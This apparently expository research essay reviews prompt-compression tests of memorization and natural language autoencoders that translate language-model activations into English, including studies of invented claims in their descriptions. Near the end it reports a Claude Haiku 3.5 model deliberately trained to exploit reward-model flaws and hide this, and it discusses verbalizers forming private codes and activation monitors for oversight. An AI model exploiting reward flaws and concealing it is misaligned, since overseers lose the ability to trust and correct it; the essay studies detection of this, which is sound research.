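The model always chooses its most likely next token, so a given prompt always produces the same output. If a 40-token sentence is in the training data and the search finds an 8-token prompt that produces it, the ratio of sentence length to prompt length is 40/8 = 5. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training text as memorized if this ratio exceeds 1, reasoning that whatever the prompt doesn't supply must come from the weights.

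The search starts with five random tokens and improves them with GCG. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. It may miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one, and a low ratio is weak evidence that the model has not memorized the text.

One objection is that the search may encode the text in the prompt in a form that people can't read. In one example, adding "Iron imper" to a request for a famous quote made a Llama 2 model produce a quotation that starts with "Imperfection is beauty". The added text includes "imper", the start of the quotation's first word. The question is whether such a prompt only selects a stored text or supplies most of it.

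With about 50,000 possible tokens, each token can carry at most 15.6 bits of information, so an eight-token prompt can carry at most 125 bits. If the 40-token sentence is as unpredictable as a typical 12-token piece of the Pile, at about 5.3 bits per token, specifying it takes about 214 bits. The prompt can't hold that much, so the rest must come from the model. But if the sentence is easy to predict, at 3 bits per token, it takes only 120 bits, and the prompt could specify all of it. A ratio of 5 between the lengths of the sentence and the prompt is therefore stronger evidence for a surprising sentence than for a predictable one. The estimate of predictability should come from a model that has never seen the sentence.

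Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the objection on text that the models could not have memorized. They found no prompt shorter than its target for any of 100 strings of random tokens, or for any of the sentences they took from news articles published after the models were trained. The random strings are the weaker test, because strings of a given length outnumber shorter prompts by about 50,000 to one, so almost none of them could have a shorter prompt, whatever the search did. The news sentences are more predictable, and some of them should have had shorter prompts if the model could use a prompt's full capacity. The failure to find any suggests that the search can't pack information into a prompt very efficiently.

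Two other results make a ratio just above 1 look less reliable. For Pythia-1.4B, 47 percent of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1, but so did 11 percent of paraphrases written by ChatGPT. Some of these paraphrases may have kept well-known phrases from the originals. In the study by Rakotonirina and colleagues, the target texts averaged 8.4 tokens, and the researchers had removed cases where the model was repeating the original passage. The prompts had ten tokens, but 73 percent of them contained unnecessary tokens, and removing these left an average of 7.4. Some of the target texts must therefore have a ratio above 1 even though the model probably composed them.

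A ratio of 5 is well outside this range, but it still has to be compared with the ratio possible without memorization. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest requiring the model to compress a text more than an ordinary compression program does, and far fewer texts meet that threshold. A more direct control would be to run the same search on a similar model that never trained on the sentence. If that model also needs only eight tokens, the ratio is not evidence of memorization.

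Some texts compress because they follow a rule or a template. The prompt "count from 1 to 1000" can produce thousands of tokens, and Schwarzschild and colleagues leave open whether such output counts as memorized. One of the Wikipedia sentences they found to be memorized says that The Burton is a historic apartment building in Indianapolis. They describe such sentences as appearing many times on the internet, but a model could also reconstruct much of this one from similar entries about other buildings, as an image generator can reproduce a layout shared by many product photographs.

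The text to test is the prompt optimized to activate the feature. The compression test may work poorly on it, because a 12-token text reaches a ratio of only 2.4 even if a five-token prompt can reproduce it. The test also measures memorization by the whole model, so a high ratio would not show that the feature responds to the text because the model memorized it. To check this, one could keep the part that seems to matter, such as the words "for example", rewrite everything around it, and measure the activation again. The activation should stay high if the feature responds to the general pattern and drop if it depends on one stored passage.

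## Written explanations of a language model's activations

An optimized prompt shows what one unit responds to, but a person still has to interpret it. A natural language autoencoder turns a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, into a few sentences of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The autoencoder is optimized during training and afterwards writes each explanation without a search.

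### From numbers to text and back

At every token of a text, each layer of a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers, the activation vector. A natural language autoencoder explains one such vector with two networks, both made from copies of the model. The verbalizer receives a fixed instruction in which the vector replaces one token's embedding, and it writes a short description. The reconstructor is a copy that ends at the layer the vector came from, and it predicts the original vector from the description alone.

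An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives a vector in place of a word, so the researchers began by training on examples. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to write Claude's summary from the vector, and the reconstructor to produce the vector from the summary.

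In the main phase of training, Claude's summaries are no longer needed. If the verbalizer writes the description $z$ for the vector $h$, and the reconstructor turns it into the vector $R(z)$, the verbalizer's reward is

$$r(h,z) = -\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

Training makes descriptions with a high reward more likely and also adjusts the reconstructor to bring $R(z)$ closer to $h$. The reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. A penalty for drifting from the style of the first phase keeps the text in English, so this penalty and Claude's summaries act as the prior.

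Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained. This is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always producing the average vector, and 1 if it reconstructs every vector perfectly. For example, if the average vector gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives an error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first phase of training and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

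### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

The researchers tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew some of what the vector should contain. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83 to 86 percent. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests show that the descriptions carry information, but not that an autoencoder is needed to get it.

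Editing a description gives stronger evidence. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. With a large enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

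In another case, the descriptions helped researchers find a fault in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had wrongly inferred the user's native language. The researchers then found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

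Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the verbalizer often invents details. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often correct than those that appeared once. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for themes and confirming important findings by other methods. However, they could check only claims about the input text, because there is no text to compare with a claim about what the model intends.

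### Three possible sources of a sentence

Suppose a model reads "My aunt moved to Reykjavik last spring", and the verbalizer writes that the text is about a relative who went to Iceland to work in fishing. The explained model may have connected Reykjavik with Iceland, in which case the vector encodes the country. Or the vector may encode little more than the input words, and the verbalizer may have added the country from its own knowledge of Reykjavik. The fishing job is not in the text and probably comes from associations the verbalizer learned in training.

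The word "Iceland" reveals something about the explained model beyond its input only if the vector encodes the country. The verbalizer may instead have supplied the word from its own knowledge. Image generators create the same ambiguity when they add a lawn to a picture of a lawn mower. The two sources are harder to separate here because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the explained model and knows the same facts. Separating them experimentally requires two models that know different things.

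### An experiment with invented people

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on two earlier methods. LIT trains a verbalizer to answer questions about the activation vectors of a whole text. Patchscopes needs no training and inserts the vector of a single token into a prompt.

They began with a test that earlier studies had used, in which the verbalizer must name, for example, the currency of the United States from the explained model's activations. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, without any activations. These are the average shares of correct answers over six kinds of question:

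| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

For Llama 3, LIT beat the baseline on two of the six kinds of question, both about athletes. On average, though, access to the activations gave no advantage, so a high score on this test is not evidence that a verbalizer reveals what the explained model has learned.

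The activations also contain enough of the input text that a verbalizer could answer questions from that text alone. Li and colleagues trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama 3, which matched or slightly beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question.

For the controlled experiment, they made up people with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the explained model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but kept the biographies from the verbalizer. In one version, the attributes fit the person's name, so a name that sounds Italian would tend to go with Italy. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the last, both the names and the attributes were made up. If the verbalizer reads the explained model's knowledge from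 its activations, it should do well on all three. These are the shares of correct answers for country of origin:

| Facts the explained model learned | Input text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT scored 0.72 on the unshuffled attributes, but the verbalizer was apparently guessing from the name. When the attributes were shuffled, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, even though the explained model had learned only the shuffled ones. On the made-up attributes, both methods scored zero for every kind of question, although a separate check confirmed that the explained model had learned them.

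Li and colleagues then trained a verbalizer on made-up biographies as well. When both the verbalizer and the explained model had learned the made-up facts, average accuracy over the six attributes was 0.24 for LIT and 0.35 for Patchscopes. When only the verbalizer had learned them, a faithful translation should never have contained them, but the averages were about the same, at 0.27 and 0.37.

Guessing and repeated attempts may inflate the absolute numbers. The larger set of biographies had at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so a verbalizer that had learned the list could guess correctly at least a tenth of the time. Patchscopes also gets many attempts per question and needs only one to be correct. Neither point weakens the evidence against the methods in the reverse case, because an explained model that never saw the made-up answers can't have supplied them.

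### Do autoencoders read more than the text?

Later experiments suggest that natural language autoencoders, which Li and colleagues did not test, do more than rewrite the input. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models that had already been trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. Each of four base models had three such versions, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The researchers gave all three versions the same prompts, none containing a secret word, and used the base model's verbalizer without further training.

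At token positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the version's own secret word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another version's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. The input and the verbalizer were the same in each case, so the difference must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions also revealed the secret word for most of the altered models when the verbalizer was given only the difference between the altered and original models' activations.

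These results are consistent with those on made-up people. Any verbalizer has already learned the words "moon" and "snow", and only has to identify which one the vector encodes. A made-up country or sport may have no equivalent in what the verbalizer has learned. If so, a verbalizer can report a familiar concept in an unfamiliar place but may replace an unfamiliar fact with a familiar one.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained the clues. The descriptions revealed information in Qwen3-8B's activations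 that the model did not report when asked directly.

### Useful descriptions full of unsupported claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the verbalizers' descriptions is made up, using the four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models. A separate language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support between 76.3 and 92.6 percent of the claims.

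The same descriptions were very informative in another test. Given only a description and ten possible continuations of the source text, the judging model picked the true continuation 96.6 to 99.0 percent of the time. One example shows how the two findings are compatible. The source text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives his real name. The description correctly refers to someone's real name but gives three different names, all false. A reader could still tell that the continuation should involve a person's name.

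A text's topic alone would often be enough to pick the right continuation, so Lek and colleagues added a harder test. They paired texts that share most of their words but have different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the start of training, the judge gave the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as much probability with the right description as with the paired text's description. Within a few hundred updates, this rose to roughly 3 to 11 times. So the descriptions contain specific information as well as general themes, even though most of their individual claims lack support.

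An unsupported claim may still be true of the activations, because a description can correctly report something that the model expects but the text hasn't yet mentioned. Lek and colleagues therefore present their figure as a measure of agreement with the source text, not of how well the descriptions explain the model's computation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about level during training. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. Neither found that better reconstruction made invented claims less common.

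A 2026 experiment shows that the reward depends little on truth. Researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another starting from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The ordinary autoencoder explained 70 percent of the variance and the other explained 68 percent. But a judge rated 7.6 percent of the ordinary autoencoder's claims as plausible, and only 0.7 percent of the other's.

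Even in the false summaries, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the part of each summary about those words still reached 0.67, so they matter a great deal for reconstruction. The false statements were also loosely related to the subject, which may have given the reconstructor further clues. In a separate run, the researchers added the same irrelevant sentence about Carthage to every summary, and training removed it within 100 updates. The reward therefore discourages text that doesn't help reconstruction, but a false statement can help if it regularly accompanies a certain kind of vector.

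### Identifying a vector and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies a vector, not whether it explains what the vector does in the model. Their example is a description with two claims, that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the claim about words. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news would leave the reward unchanged, and a false claim about the model's purpose would earn the same reward as long as its wording led to the same reconstructed vector.

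One reply is that false claims seem to help less than true ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the subject increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld answer that one would expect this order if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, since true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about the model's purpose.

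*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested claims by replacing them one at a time with false alternatives. In the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because a related check detected a subject known to be in the vector only 28 percent of the time. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely on the description's general meaning and very little on any single fact.

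The verbalizer and reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which a false statement reliably stands for some property of the vector. In Dingeto's experiments with artificial texts, this happened in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of these false statements, but it could use the true ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing the order of their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the verbalizers were not encoding much hidden information in word choice or order. But a translation keeps false names and facts, so the test could miss a code made of false claims.

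The edited couplet answers the argument better, because changing the description changed the model's output as predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept that such an experiment shows that the word "rabbit" refers to a state that affects the rhyme. They add that the evidence came from the experiment, not the reconstruction score. That seems right, and it means that each important claim needs its own test. Such tests are hardest to design for hidden aims, where nobody knows the correct description in advance.

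### Training changes that reduce invention

A description can add useful information without increasing the reward, even when the reconstructor is perfect. Lek and colleagues give an example in which a vector of length 1 points right, left, up or down with equal probability. Without a description, the reconstructor might guess "right". The squared distances to the four possible vectors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. If a description correctly narrows the choice to "right or left", the squared distances for the same guess are 0 and 4, which also average 2, so the average reward doesn't increase even though the description rules out half the possibilities.

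Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points to the upper right, knowing that the vector is horizontal makes "right" the likely answer. This is the same task that image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn, with a description of the vector in place of the prompt. These are the results for the three retrained models:

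| Explained model | Unsupported claims, usual reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Correct continuation, usual reward | Correct continuation, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

The improvement costs little in usefulness, but most claims still lack support.

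Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy. For the last 50 updates, they had a language model reward claims it could confirm from the text and penalize claims it could refute. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the verbalizer became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes training on preferences between outputs to address the same problem.

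Rewards based on the source text favour statements about what the model read, but the aim is to learn what the model did with it. A verbalizer could become perfectly accurate by summarizing the input, without ever mentioning the model's unstated plans.

Dingeto instead changes the explained model by adding small predictors during its training, which train it to represent chosen facts in a form that a simple linear formula can extract from the activations. This makes it possible to check the verbalizer's claims about those facts without relying on the reconstructor. In a small language model with 160 million weights, such a check ranked a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the extra training. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and applying it to a finished model requires training that model further.

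Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders to audit models before release, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.6. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more of what goes wrong.

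### Invented details and copied documents

Verbalizers invent details at high rates, but this does not show that they copy training documents. The false names in the description of Jonn Hart, for example, may not come from any one document. A verbalizer could also copy a sentence from its training data that happens to be true of the input, and checking it against the source text would reveal no error.

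None of these studies searched the training data for passages that the descriptions might have copied. The closest evidence comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to have a hidden aim. Its training data included fabricated documents about a supposed University of Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these flaws and hide this.

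Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for this model on ordinary text that did not include the fabricated documents. The descriptions still sometimes named the Oxford study, including for general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?" The researchers interpret this as the autoencoder drawing knowledge out of the explained model. But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so it had learned from the same documents and could have supplied the name itself.

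Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular flaws that the model exploited but did not mention reward models, so the verbalizer's starting knowledge can't fully explain the mentions of reward models. Naming a study is also much less than reproducing a passage about it, so the result shows recall of a training document's subject, not a near-copy of its text.

The reverse case from Li and colleagues would help separate the sources. One could apply the same verbalizer to activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which was never trained on the fabricated documents. If the descriptions still named the Oxford study, the name must come from the verbalizer. One could also train a new verbalizer, starting from the original model, and apply it to the altered model's activations. If the new verbalizer named the study, the information must have come through the activations.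 A failure to name it would be harder to interpret, because a verbalizer may be unable to name a study absent from its training data, as with the made-up attributes.

The verbalizer sometimes quotes the input word for word, so a search for copied passages would first have to remove everything it quotes. The remaining text could then go through the same kind of corpus search as an optimized prompt. Stock phrases such as "formal academic tone" will match thousands of documents whether or not anything was copied, so the matches would have to be compared with those for a second verbalizer that described the same activations but had not trained on the suspected document.
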